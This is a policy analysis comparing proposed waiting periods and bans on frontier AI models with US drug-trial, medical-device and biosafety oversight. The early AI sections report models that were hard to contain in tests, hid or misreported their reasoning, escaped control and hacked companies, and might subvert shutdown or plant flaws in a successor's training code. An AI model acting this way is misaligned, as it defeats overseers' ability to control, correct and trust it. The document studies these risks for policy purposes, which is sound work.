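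Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the model's results are. But whatever the exact figures, a short wait can't slow research much if last month's model is nearly as good as the new one.

Häggström is scornful of the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new commitment, he changed the slower speed to 85 km/h. Even over six more generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days.

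Lifland is more favourable, partly because the experiment lets a company practise. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), he and a colleague who posts as "romeo" also compare waits before deployment with a cap on the share of computing power a company spends on improving its models. They slightly prefer the cap because it slows research immediately, but would ideally combine the two.

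A wait can also be useful for testing, even if it causes little delay. Wang expects longer waits to become necessary because some problems appear only when models work in large groups, remember past work or spend a long time on a task. However, the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged only in real use, so ten days of safety tests might have missed it, just as Anthropic's 24-hour review did.

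### How far internal models are ahead

The case for releasing models first depends partly on how far public models lag behind internal ones. Brinton estimated this from a METR chart of Anthropic's public and internal models. For each day from late February to late September 2026, he compared the capabilities available inside the company with those the public had. The average gap was about 5 points on AECI, the chart's capability index. It rose to 5.4 when he accounted for a period in which the public lost access to Fable, one of Anthropic's released models, and fell to 4.5 under other assumptions.

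This is a useful first estimate, but it covers only one company over seven months. The chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it omits any earlier use by a small research team, and the true gap may be larger. The average also doesn't show how wide the gap was at its peak. Nor can we tell from a five-point gap on a general index whether the internal model was better at writing essays or at breaking into computers.

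Patel expects the gap to grow. Releasing a model takes work that doesn't advance AI research, such as building filters and an interface, arranging access through cloud companies and training the model to design slides. A company racing to build the next model will be tempted to skip this work. It may also fear a political reaction if each release threatens more jobs. As progress speeds up, a two-month delay will mean a larger difference in ability.

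Some staff at AI companies already doubt that their companies can release their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some insiders wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

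The sources are unnamed, and alarmed people are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But Anthropic did not dismiss the concern. A spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### Whether to release a dangerous model first

If those employees are right, Patel's rule looks alarming, because a company would have to release a model that its own staff feared before using it to build another. Patel answers that the company need not release the model, but it could not declare the model too dangerous for the public and then use it to build its successor. He compares that to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. The company could leave the model unused or keep working on the safeguards.

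Patel also argues that the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before trusting a model with AI research. This is too strong, because a model might faithfully follow instructions, including those of a terrorist who found the right wording. Such a model would be fairly safe in the hands of a hundred vetted engineers but not ten million strangers. Another model might refuse every harmful request from the public and still plant flaws in its successor's training code. Months of public use might never reveal this, because customers don't ask it to train frontier models.

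*Beware delaying public deployment* also favours a small gap between internal and public models but takes misuse more seriously than Patel does. It argues that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term, but that the effect over one to five years is unclear. Public use shows people what the models can do and gives defenders time to prepare, so a long delay followed by a sudden release could be worse. The post considers the risk of catastrophe from models like Mythos quite low and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training.

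Release also helps rivals, who could use the model in their own research or train cheaper models on its answers, which the post calls "plausibly the biggest downside". Patel suggests that public versions might refuse to do advanced AI research. That would protect the company's lead but prevent the public from testing the ability that makes the internal version dangerous.

Releasing a model first therefore makes most sense when the main danger is that it might act against its users. If the main danger is that a user might build a weapon with it, outside evaluators working inside the company could provide some scrutiny without a public release. In both cases, the post seems right in its main advice that governments should be wary of delaying a model's release while leaving its internal use unregulated.

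### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop some models before anyone builds them. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September, the day Fortune published the Associated Press report *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill has not become law.

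According to a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying an AI system that matched or exceeded human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. The ban would also cover systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because the ban covers development, it would apply even to a system kept in a laboratory.

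The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause resembles the US government's pause on funding for risky virus research, but with criminal penalties. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that tried to evade the rules would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

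The bill's most disputed part is its "precursor" traits, which would bring a system under the ban before it was superintelligent. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives the example of subverting shutdown commands, and the summary lists unauthorised cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities. But the announcement also cites systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had already escaped control and hacked other companies. Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

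The sponsors could reply that this is why they want a pause, and that the agency would supervise the removal of such traits. Removing them without damaging the model may be hard, since finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. The ban could also cover safety researchers' "model organisms", which are models deliberately given harmful traits for study. The sponsors' summary mentions no exception for them.

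The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long called for an AI agency, also opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) is open to a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

In November, Casar called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI and described it as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. This would target the process that Amodei wants to limit, and Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised". But the ban's scope would be hard to define. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, and a ban on any AI help would stop such ordinary work. If the ban covered only research with no human involvement, a company might comply by having one engineer approve whatever the model proposed.

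### Competition with China

Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. Under the project's model, a 60-to-90-day wait could use up much of that lead, or all of it if the lead is at the low end of the estimate.

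The group replies that much of China's progress comes from training on American models and using American methods, so slower progress in the United States would slow China too. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if American development stopped, and the United States could speed up again if China came close. American companies also cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, and building a model faster gains little if China can steal it soon afterward.

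Amodei adds that the United States can restrain China in other ways, as Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He supports three bills, including one on AI chip security.

These replies are convincing for waits of a few months but much less so for the longer slowdown Lifland wants, as he concedes. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he would pause AI research now and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If talks failed and China raced ahead, he would let development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

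### Relabelling and safety research

Anthropic's wait applies to research aimed at improving capabilities, so a company with similar rules could avoid the wait by calling the same work safety research or routine engineering. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research from a model's activity. But it expects most projects to mix safety and capabilities research, which it believes a regulator would find very hard to separate.

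Wang's rule is harder to evade because it bars everything except safety testing. The fingerprint lets an auditor confirm that staff are using the same weights the company filed, though it does not cover the tools and permissions they give the model. Her rule also compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements can add up to trigger a new wait even if each is too minor to trigger one alone. A company that wrongly claimed a model was not covered would face a penalty.

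But a strict rule can delay safety research. Under Wang's rule, researchers could test a new model for deception during the wait but could not use it to help invent better tests. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring from its nine-month rule, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

Its more promising idea is to reserve some of a company's computing power for safety research and require the company to publish the results and most of the code. A company that secretly used that computing power to improve its models would be sharing the improvement with its competitors. Publication could expose trade secrets or discourage researchers from using the newest models, so the proposal would start with about 5% of computing power and allow some redactions.

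### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it should restrain. Amodei had acknowledged in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's support for regulation attracted this accusation.

The charge is somewhat convincing against the plan's requirements for testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, which smaller competitors would find harder to meet. It is less convincing against the waiting period. If "significantly greater capabilities" means greater than those of the best existing models, the wait would mainly restrain the leading companies and leave others free to catch up. If it means greater than those of the company's own previous model, a newcomer would have to wait too.

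Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted the law mainly to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees with Amodei on both.

Matthew Petti objects more broadly in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more concentrated in a few companies. His objection applies most clearly to the idea, which some of Mills's sources raised, of keeping frontier models inside the companies that built them. A law that made release difficult but left internal use unrestricted would give those companies sole use of the strongest models, even if lawmakers didn't intend that.

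## Do conditional exemptions protect people without stopping research? Drugs and medical devices

The usual precedent for conditions on unreleased AI models is the American system for drug trials, which Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tightened after the thalidomide disaster. Its record is fairly good. Serious harm to healthy volunteers is rare, and in 2013 the FDA stopped only about one in eleven new applications. But how much of this safety comes from the conditions is hard to tell. Three of the worst known trial accidents since 1999 happened after regulators had let the trials begin.

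### How the drug exemption works

Federal law bans companies from shipping a new drug across state lines until the FDA approves it for sale. Under Part 312 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Investigational New Drug Application*), a drug with an investigational new drug application (IND) in effect is "exempt from the premarketing approval requirements", and companies may ship it for clinical trials. The regulation still includes the IND's older name, "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug".

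The sponsor (the company, university or person responsible for the trial) first sends the FDA a plan for the coming year and a protocol for each study. The filing also describes how the sponsor makes the drug, what the drug did in animals and laboratory tests, and what happened to anyone who has already taken it. The sponsor must explain why these results make the trial reasonably safe and name the people who reached that conclusion. A protocol for a first trial can be little more than an outline, but it must give details on points critical to safety, such as how doctors will monitor the volunteers' vital signs.

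The IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a hold or lets the trial start sooner, so a trial can begin without the FDA's explicit approval. The FDA can put a first trial on hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, the investigators are unqualified, their brochure on the drug is misleading, or the filing contains too little information to judge the risk. It can also halt a running trial, by telephone if necessary. The trial then takes no new volunteers, and existing ones come off the drug unless the FDA decides that stopping would be less safe for them.

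Once the sponsor has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to reply. If it misses that deadline, the trial stays on hold until it replies. If a trial presents an immediate and substantial danger, the agency can terminate the IND at once and offer the sponsor a hearing afterwards.

Each trial also needs approval from an institutional review board, which is an ethics committee. The board can reject a protocol or demand changes, and it continues to review the trial while it runs. Volunteers must normally give informed consent. A sponsor that wants to test a drug on people who cannot consent, such as unconscious emergency patients, has to file a separate IND and wait for the FDA's written permission before starting.

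Testing usually has three phases, which can overlap:

- **Phase 1** gives the drug to people for the first time, generally 20 to 80 of them, to study side effects and how the body processes it.
- **Phase 2** tests whether it works in patients, usually no more than several hundred.
- **Phase 3** gathers further evidence on benefits and risks from several hundred to several thousand people.

The number of people exposed to a trial drug grows as evidence accumulates. A sponsor that wants to raise the dose beyond the protocol must first send the change to the FDA and get the ethics board's approval, but doesn't have to wait another 30 days. If a change is needed to remove an immediate hazard, the sponsor can make it at once and report it afterwards.

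### What sponsors must report, and what they may not sell

A sponsor must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 calendar days of determining that it qualifies, notifying both the FDA and every investigator using the drug. To qualify, there must be some evidence that the drug caused the reaction, but a single case can be enough if the event is rare and of a kind that drugs are known to cause. If an unexpected reaction kills someone or puts them at immediate risk of death, the deadline is seven days after the sponsor first receives the information.

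The 15-day duty also covers findings that suggest a significant risk before the drug has hurt anyone, such as evidence that it causes birth defects in animals. It is less strict about near misses in volunteers, because the definition of a life-threatening event excludes one that might have killed the person only if it had been more severe. Doctors may still judge such an event serious for other reasons.

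Every year the sponsor also sends the FDA a progress report that lists deaths, the most common and most serious side effects, and volunteers who dropped out after an adverse event. The agency can use it to spot patterns that no report of a single event would reveal.

The conditions also limit commercial use. A sponsor cannot advertise the drug as safe or effective, test-market it, or unduly prolong a trial after the results appear good enough to support an application for approval. It can charge participants only with the FDA's written permission, after showing that the drug's cost is extraordinary and that the trial could not go ahead without charging. Even then, it can recover only the direct costs of supplying the drug. These rules remove much of the incentive to sell a product under the name of research.

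Research that involves no human subjects needs no IND. A chemist can make a new compound and test it on cells or laboratory animals without telling the FDA first, as long as anyone who ships it for that purpose follows the rules on research-only labelling. Other laws may still apply, and the results go into the IND if the compound reaches a human trial. Researchers discard most compounds before that point, so the IND conditions apply to only a small part of drug research.

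Some studies of drugs already on sale need no IND either, but they must still have ethics review and informed consent. They also cannot involve a dose, a way of taking the drug or a group of patients that significantly increases the risk.

### Devices: conditions that vary with risk

Part 812, the equivalent regulation for medical devices, sorts studies into three tiers. West Virginia University's *SOP 023 Research Involving Investigational Devices and HUDs*, a guide for its researchers, explains how the tiers work.

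| Tier | What the sponsor needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant risk | An application to the FDA and ethics approval; the study can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects | Many implants |
| Non-significant risk | A research label, ethics approval and other basic duties, but no application to the FDA | Most daily-wear contact lenses |
| Exempt | No application under Part 812 | A device shipped solely for research on laboratory animals |

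Under eCFR's *§ 812.2 Applicability*, a sponsor in the middle tier is treated as having an approved application unless the FDA has told the sponsor to file one. College of St. Scholastica's *SOP #40 Research Studies Involving Investigational Medical Devices* gives more examples of low-risk devices, including heel cups and ultrasonic tooth cleaners. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) also exempts some custom devices, but not when the maker is using one to gather evidence for commercial sale.

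This saves the FDA from reviewing thousands of studies of contact lenses, but the sponsor judges the risk first. The ethics board can disagree, and the FDA makes the final decision, though it may not know that a low-risk study exists. So a sponsor that wrongly puts its device in the middle tier avoids federal review unless the board notices the mistake.

### Thalidomide and the weak exemption

The FDA had far less information about drug trials before 1963. Companies had no duty to prove that a drug was safe until the late 1930s, after a medicine killed 107 people (WETA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, 2026). The 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act then required evidence of safety before sale, but exempted drugs intended solely for investigation by qualified experts. A company had to label the drug as investigational and get statements from the doctors who received it, but did not have to tell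 the FDA what it was testing, on whom or with what results.

The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati began giving American doctors samples of thalidomide, a sedative, in 1959, according to *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, an account by a survivors' group. In 1960 its parent, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell the drug. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, thought the company's claims were "too glowing" for the evidence. Under the law at the time, an application succeeded automatically unless the FDA rejected it by the deadline, so she kept asking for more data, including evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

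Her refusal to approve the drug for sale did not stop its distribution for research. A guest on The Diane Rehm Show (2010) said companies sent pills to doctors across the country and asked them to try the pills on patients and report back, without any control group. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that by 1962 Richardson-Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with malformations.

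The true figures may be higher, because no law required doctors to record who received the drug or to check on them later. Evidence from doctors could also be unreliable. Retro Report's *Thalidomide* describes a June 1961 article that called the drug safe in late pregnancy. It appeared under a doctor's name, but the company's medical director had written it.

In November 1961, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to birth defects. The drug's German maker told Merrell on 29 November that it was withdrawing thalidomide, and Merrell telephoned the FDA the next day, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. The American public did not learn of the danger until the summer of 1962. For months afterwards, nobody knew how much of the drug was still in the United States.

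Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that year, and the new rules took effect on 7 February 1963. A sponsor now had to send the FDA an outline of each trial, with the results of earlier tests and the investigators' qualifications, then monitor the trial and report its findings. Investigators had to record how much of the drug they received and who took it. The amendments also ended automatic approval for sale and required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe.

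These duties might have prevented some of the American cases, but probably not all. Records would have helped doctors find patients after Germany withdrew the drug in November 1961, and so protected women who would otherwise have taken it after that. They could not have helped a woman who had already taken it early in pregnancy. Prior review might have limited the trials to fewer and better-qualified doctors, but animal tests at the time did not routinely look for birth defects, so the FDA could easily have let a trial begin. The most we can conclude is that the weak exemption made the harm larger and slower to discover. Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug for sale probably protected far more people than these duties would have, since more than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with defects linked to thalidomide.

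Poor research went well beyond one company. In a memoir on the FDA's website, Kelsey recalls being shocked by some of the studies companies submitted around 1960. She also describes an earlier trial at the University of South Dakota in which two volunteers died after receiving a morphine-like drug. A young assistant, supervising because the senior investigator was ill, may have mixed up two solutions of very different strengths. Kelsey thought the deaths showed the need for control over investigational drugs.

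The stronger rules did not prevent later research even on thalidomide. By 1997, doctors had given it to hundreds of people under individual-patient INDs, according to an FDA article. In 1998 the agency approved it for a complication of leprosy, with a registration scheme and pregnancy tests to prevent exposure in the womb.

### Three accidents under stronger rules

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disorder that stops the body from clearing ammonia. In September 1999 he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors infused a modified cold virus carrying a working gene into his liver. He died four days later after a massive immune reaction.

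The trial had an IND, ethics approval and a signed consent form. But FDA inspectors found that the researchers had not promptly reported earlier volunteers' serious liver reactions, which should have halted the trial. The consent form also omitted the deaths of monkeys that had received a similar treatment. The US Department of Justice made similar allegations in a case that the university and a partner hospital settled in 2005 for about $1 million in total, without admitting wrongdoing.

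After the death, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked researchers who used similar viruses for their past reports. The researchers submitted reports of 691 serious adverse events, but they had reported only 39 of these to the NIH on time. The FDA put the university's gene therapy trials on hold in January 2000, and the two agencies tightened monitoring of the field. This was a failure to meet the conditions, and the FDA could not act on reactions that nobody had reported to it. It also suggests that reporting duties need inspection, since the gap came to light only because a patient died.

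The TGN1412 trial was a different kind of failure. The drug was an antibody designed to activate immune cells in an unusually direct way, and British regulators authorised its first trial in people. On 13 March 2006, staff at a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave it to six healthy men at intervals of about ten minutes. The dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. Within hours, all six men had a severe inflammatory reaction and were heading for organ failure. They survived, but one lost fingers and parts of his toes.

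British inspectors found no error in the trial's conduct that explained the reaction. Later research showed that the monkeys' immune cells lacked the drug's target at a crucial stage of the cells' development, so the animal tests could not have revealed the danger. A government expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff recommended in December 2006 that the starting dose take account of the smallest amount likely to have any biological effect, and that staff wait long enough between the first volunteers to see how each one reacts. Neither measure requires anyone to predict the particular harm. A longer gap would probably have limited the injuries to one man.

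The trial of BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France, involved both an unknown danger and a slow response. The Portuguese company Bial hoped the drug would treat pain. Before the group on the highest repeated dose began treatment in January 2016, 84 volunteers had taken it without a known serious reaction. On the evening of 10 January, one man in that group went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave the other five men another dose without first finding out how ill he was. He died a week later, and four of the five developed neurological symptoms.

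French health inspectors criticised the decision to continue and the failure to tell the other volunteers, who might have withdrawn their consent. They also found that the company took too long to inform the national drug agency, which learned of the case on 14 January. Under the European Medicines Agency's revised guidance, which took effect in 2018, sponsors should set firmer rules in advance for raising doses and stopping a trial.

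In all three cases an authority had reviewed the plan and allowed the trial. The two European trials needed explicit authorisation, which is stricter in form than the American rule that a trial may start if the regulator doesn't object within 30 days. Prior review missed dangers that nobody understood yet, so protection depended on whether staff waited after the first dose, noticed harm, stopped dosing and reported it. The 30-day wait, which gets the most attention from people who want to copy the American system, would have made little difference to any of these accidents.

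### How often early trials harm volunteers

The best-known accidents are a poor guide to how dangerous a typical trial is. In *Quantifying the risks of non-oncology phase I research in healthy volunteers* (2015), Emanuel, Bedarida and colleagues pooled 394 phase 1 trials that Pfizer had run at its own research centres. Of the 11,028 healthy people who received a study drug, 34 (about 0.3%) had a serious adverse event and none died.

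Zero deaths among 11,028 participants is consistent with a true death rate of up to about 1 in 3,700. The data also come from one large company with experienced staff, so they may understate the risk at smaller or less careful firms.

Cancer trials are more dangerous because the patients are already very ill and researchers often raise the dose until side effects become severe. *Early drug development in solid tumours* (Chihara et al., 2022) reports a 0.7% rate of treatment-related deaths among nearly 14,000 patients in 465 phase 1 trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. Regulators accept this risk because, unlike healthy volunteers, some of these patients benefit from the treatment and many have no good alternative.

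These rates suggest that, under the present conditions, thousands of people can take drugs of unknown safety with few serious injuries. They do not show what the rates would be without those conditions, because researchers have no comparable group of modern trials that lacked them. Other factors may also keep injuries rare. Companies have their own reasons to be careful, including lawsuits and the money they would lose if a promising drug hurt someone, and laboratory science has improved greatly since 1963.

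### What the conditions cost researchers

Lapteva and Pariser studied investigational new drug applications submitted to the FDA's main drug centre in 2013 and found that the agency put about 9% of roughly 1,400 on hold. Many of these trials could go ahead once the sponsor had fixed the problem. The FDA therefore uses holds selectively, and most sponsors wait 30 days at most.

But the hold rate leaves out the extra work sponsors do because they fear a hold. Karim Mikhail, then acting head of the FDA centre that regulates biological drugs, wrote in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that sponsors routinely submit more data than the agency needs because they are unsure what it requires. The agency estimates in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) that companies could save 6 to 12 months by producing only the data appropriate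 to a first trial.

The 30-day waiting period is a small part of the delay. According to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sponsors take an average of 380 days from asking for a first meeting with the FDA to filing an IND. After the wait, ethics review, contract negotiations and other steps can take up to 13 more months before the first patient enrols. In a large trial without federal funding, dozens of hospitals may each ask their own ethics board to review the same protocol. HHS calls this duplication a burden without any corresponding benefit to participants.

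Some of this time goes into necessary laboratory work, and sponsors cause some of the delay themselves. But judging by the figures, unclear requirements and repeated reviews seem to cause more delay than a fixed 30-day deadline. Sponsors can plan around the deadline, but a vague standard encourages them to run another study just in case.

The federal reforms of 2026 mostly do not change the formal conditions. As of the government's June update to its online text, the main sections on filing, safety reports and holds had not been amended since 2010 or earlier. In September, the FDA (2026) opened a pilot programme that aims to solve problems early and reduce holds by letting the agency review parts of an IND before the sponsor formally files. Outside research institutions advise the sponsor on the safety data and trial plan, but the 30-day review and the FDA's power to impose a hold remain.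 In November, the agency's acting commissioner reported strong interest in the pilot, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*.

The health department is also considering a rule that would require each multi-site trial to use a single ethics board. This needs formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026).

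### Peltzman's estimate of lost drugs

A larger possible harm is that companies never develop some treatments. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after, according to Tantibanchachai. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much of this fall the law caused. He used the pre-1962 relationship between drug sales and the number of new drugs that followed to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments. By his count, there would have been about 41 a year instead of roughly 16, and he attributed the whole gap to the law.

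Peltzman then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money that patients saved by avoiding ineffective ones. He concluded that the amendments, which were meant to protect patients, had cost consumers far more than they saved, with a net effect like a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

His critics challenged the assumption that new drugs would have kept pace with the market without the amendments. Donald Kennedy, then FDA commissioner, argued in 1978 that the decline had begun before the amendments and had also affected other countries. In a study that year, the economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tested this by comparing the United States with Britain, which tightened its rules later and less severely. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the American law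 substantially reduced research productivity, but that something else caused much of the fall.

Counting new drugs also gives a major advance the same weight as a slight variation on an existing pill. Peltzman tried to measure drugs' value by their sales, but sales are a poor measure if doctors take years to discover that a drug doesn't work.

More importantly, the 1962 amendments changed several things at once. They required notice and records for trials, but also made companies prove effectiveness before sale, which usually takes large and expensive studies. Peltzman's estimate covers all these changes together, with no separate figure for the conditions on trials. It is a serious warning that requiring approval for sale may reduce the number of drugs, but only weak evidence that notice, ethics review and safety reports do.

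### Australia's lighter scheme

Australia is a closer comparison because it changed the conditions on trials but did not remove them. Since 1991, most sponsors have been able to use the Clinical Trial Notification scheme. A hospital or independent ethics committee reviews the safety data and the protocol, and the sponsor then notifies the national regulator, which does not assess the data before the trial begins. Trials of some higher-risk biological products need the regulator's approval through a separate route. The regulator can still stop a trial, and sponsors must still report serious reactions.

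Australian trials can start within 70 days of a final protocol, according to the US health department, but it also calls the US waiting period comparable to Australia's. Much of Australia's advantage therefore seems to come from steps before and after the wait, including a single main review by people who can assess science and ethics together. Australia also gives small companies a refundable tax offset of up to 43.5% of eligible research spending, so lighter rules are not the only reason sponsors choose it.

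Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) describes proposals from American politicians in both parties for something similar. Senator Bill Cassidy has suggested quicker clearance for low-risk phase 1 trials, while Representative Jake Auchincloss wants the FDA to try out oversight by certified outside bodies. A House committee has encouraged the agency to run an Australian-style pilot. The FDA has asked Congress for an optional, faster route based on risk.

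The Australian scheme is good evidence that a country can run many first trials without a central regulator reviewing each one in advance. The scheme depends on ethics committees having enough expertise to spot a dangerous protocol and being willing to refuse it, even when the sponsor could take its trial to another committee.

Volunteers' safety under it is much harder to compare, because serious harm is so rare. Suppose that 0.3% of healthy volunteers have a serious adverse event under one system and 0.45% under another, a 50% increase. A study would need about 26,000 volunteers in each system, more than twice as many as in all of the Pfizer trials, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A country could weaken its conditions and see no clear change in the figures for years, even if more people were getting hurt.

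## Can laboratories be trusted to contain and review their own work? Biosafety

A drug trial mainly endangers its volunteers, but a laboratory accident can also infect neighbours who never agreed to the risk, years before there is a product to sell. Biologists therefore sort experiments by risk before they begin, and leave most of the checking to a committee at the laboratory's own institution. This has worked well for routine genetic engineering. The record with dangerous pathogens is more mixed, because some institutions have hidden accidents or tolerated known faults, and nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

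### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974, a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. Some scientists feared that gut bacteria carrying cancer genes might escape and spread from person to person.

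The moratorium was voluntary and short. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under containment that matched the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. They largely set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering people's genes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their approach into detailed guidelines in 1976.

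The NIH Guidelines, last revised in April 2024, start by sorting organisms into four risk groups. Risk Group 1 organisms do not make healthy adults ill. Those in Risk Group 2 rarely cause serious disease, and treatment is often available. Organisms in Risk Groups 3 and 4 can kill, and there may be a vaccine or treatment for those in Group 3 but not for those in Group 4.

Laboratories contain organisms at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is an ordinary laboratory bench, while Level 4 is a sealed laboratory for the deadliest agents. The level often matches the agent's risk group, but it also depends on the experiment. Researchers may grow dengue virus at Level 2, for example, but should use a higher level to study how it spreads between animals. They can also add containment by using a strain that survives poorly outside the laboratory.

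The scientist makes the first risk assessment, and the type of experiment determines who else must approve it.

| Who must approve it or know about it | Example |
|---|---|
| The NIH director and the local committee, before work starts | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors rely on, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally |
| NIH's science policy office and the local committee, before work starts | Cloning the gene for a toxin as lethal as botulinum |
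| The local committee and any other regulator involved, before work starts | Gene therapy in a volunteer |
| The local committee, before work starts | Adding genes to a microbe in Risk Groups 2 to 4 |
| The local committee, by notice when work starts | Combining genes from harmless bacteria |
| Nobody | Buying genetically modified mice |

For an experiment in the first row, NIH must also publish the proposal and allow at least 15 days for public comment. In the notice tier, the committee still reviews the experiment, but the scientist can begin before the review is finished.

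A local committee has at least five members. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community. Members cannot review their own projects or ones in which they have a direct financial interest, but they may well review a colleague's work. The institution must give the public the committee's minutes on request.

Laboratories must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations to NIH within 30 days. They must immediately report a clear exposure at Biosafety Level 2, and even a possible exposure at Levels 3 and 4. These rules therefore cover some near misses, which California's SB 53 mostly leaves out.

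### How gene-splicing became exempt

NIH began relaxing the Guidelines in 1978, partly because scientists had tested the dangers they feared. Working under the highest level of containment, NIH researchers put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into a weakened laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Mice that ate the living bacteria did not become infected, and other studies showed that the strain survived poorly in the gut. Over the next few years, NIH lowered the containment required for most work with this strain and then exempted much of it.

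The exemptions now cover many experiments with standard laboratory strains of bacteria and yeast, as well as DNA that cannot copy itself in a living cell. The NIH director can add a class of experiments after public notice and comment if the director finds that it poses no significant risk to health or the environment. But cloning a gene for a very potent toxin still needs federal approval, even in a harmless strain.

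Decades of routine work support these decisions. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections*, a literature review, mentions few reports of infections or accidents involving genetically modified organisms. The review also calls the data on laboratory infections limited, but an epidemic of the kind scientists feared in 1974 would have been hard to miss. This good record comes mainly from work on harmless organisms with added genes, so it is poor evidence for relaxing the rules on organisms that already cause disease.

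Oversight of gene therapy followed the same path much later. A federal advisory committee used to review trials that raised new questions, and researchers sent separate reports to NIH. NIH proposed ending both requirements in 2018 and did so the next year to avoid duplicating other regulators' work. The FDA and the local committees still oversee the trials. But the duplication had once been useful, because NIH's request for past reports after Jesse Gelsinger's death exposed unreported reactions in gene therapy.

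### Rules with the force of law

The Guidelines are conditions on research money. The United States also has binding law for the most dangerous agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress ordered controls on "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that includes anthrax, smallpox and ricin. The health and agriculture departments run the programme jointly.

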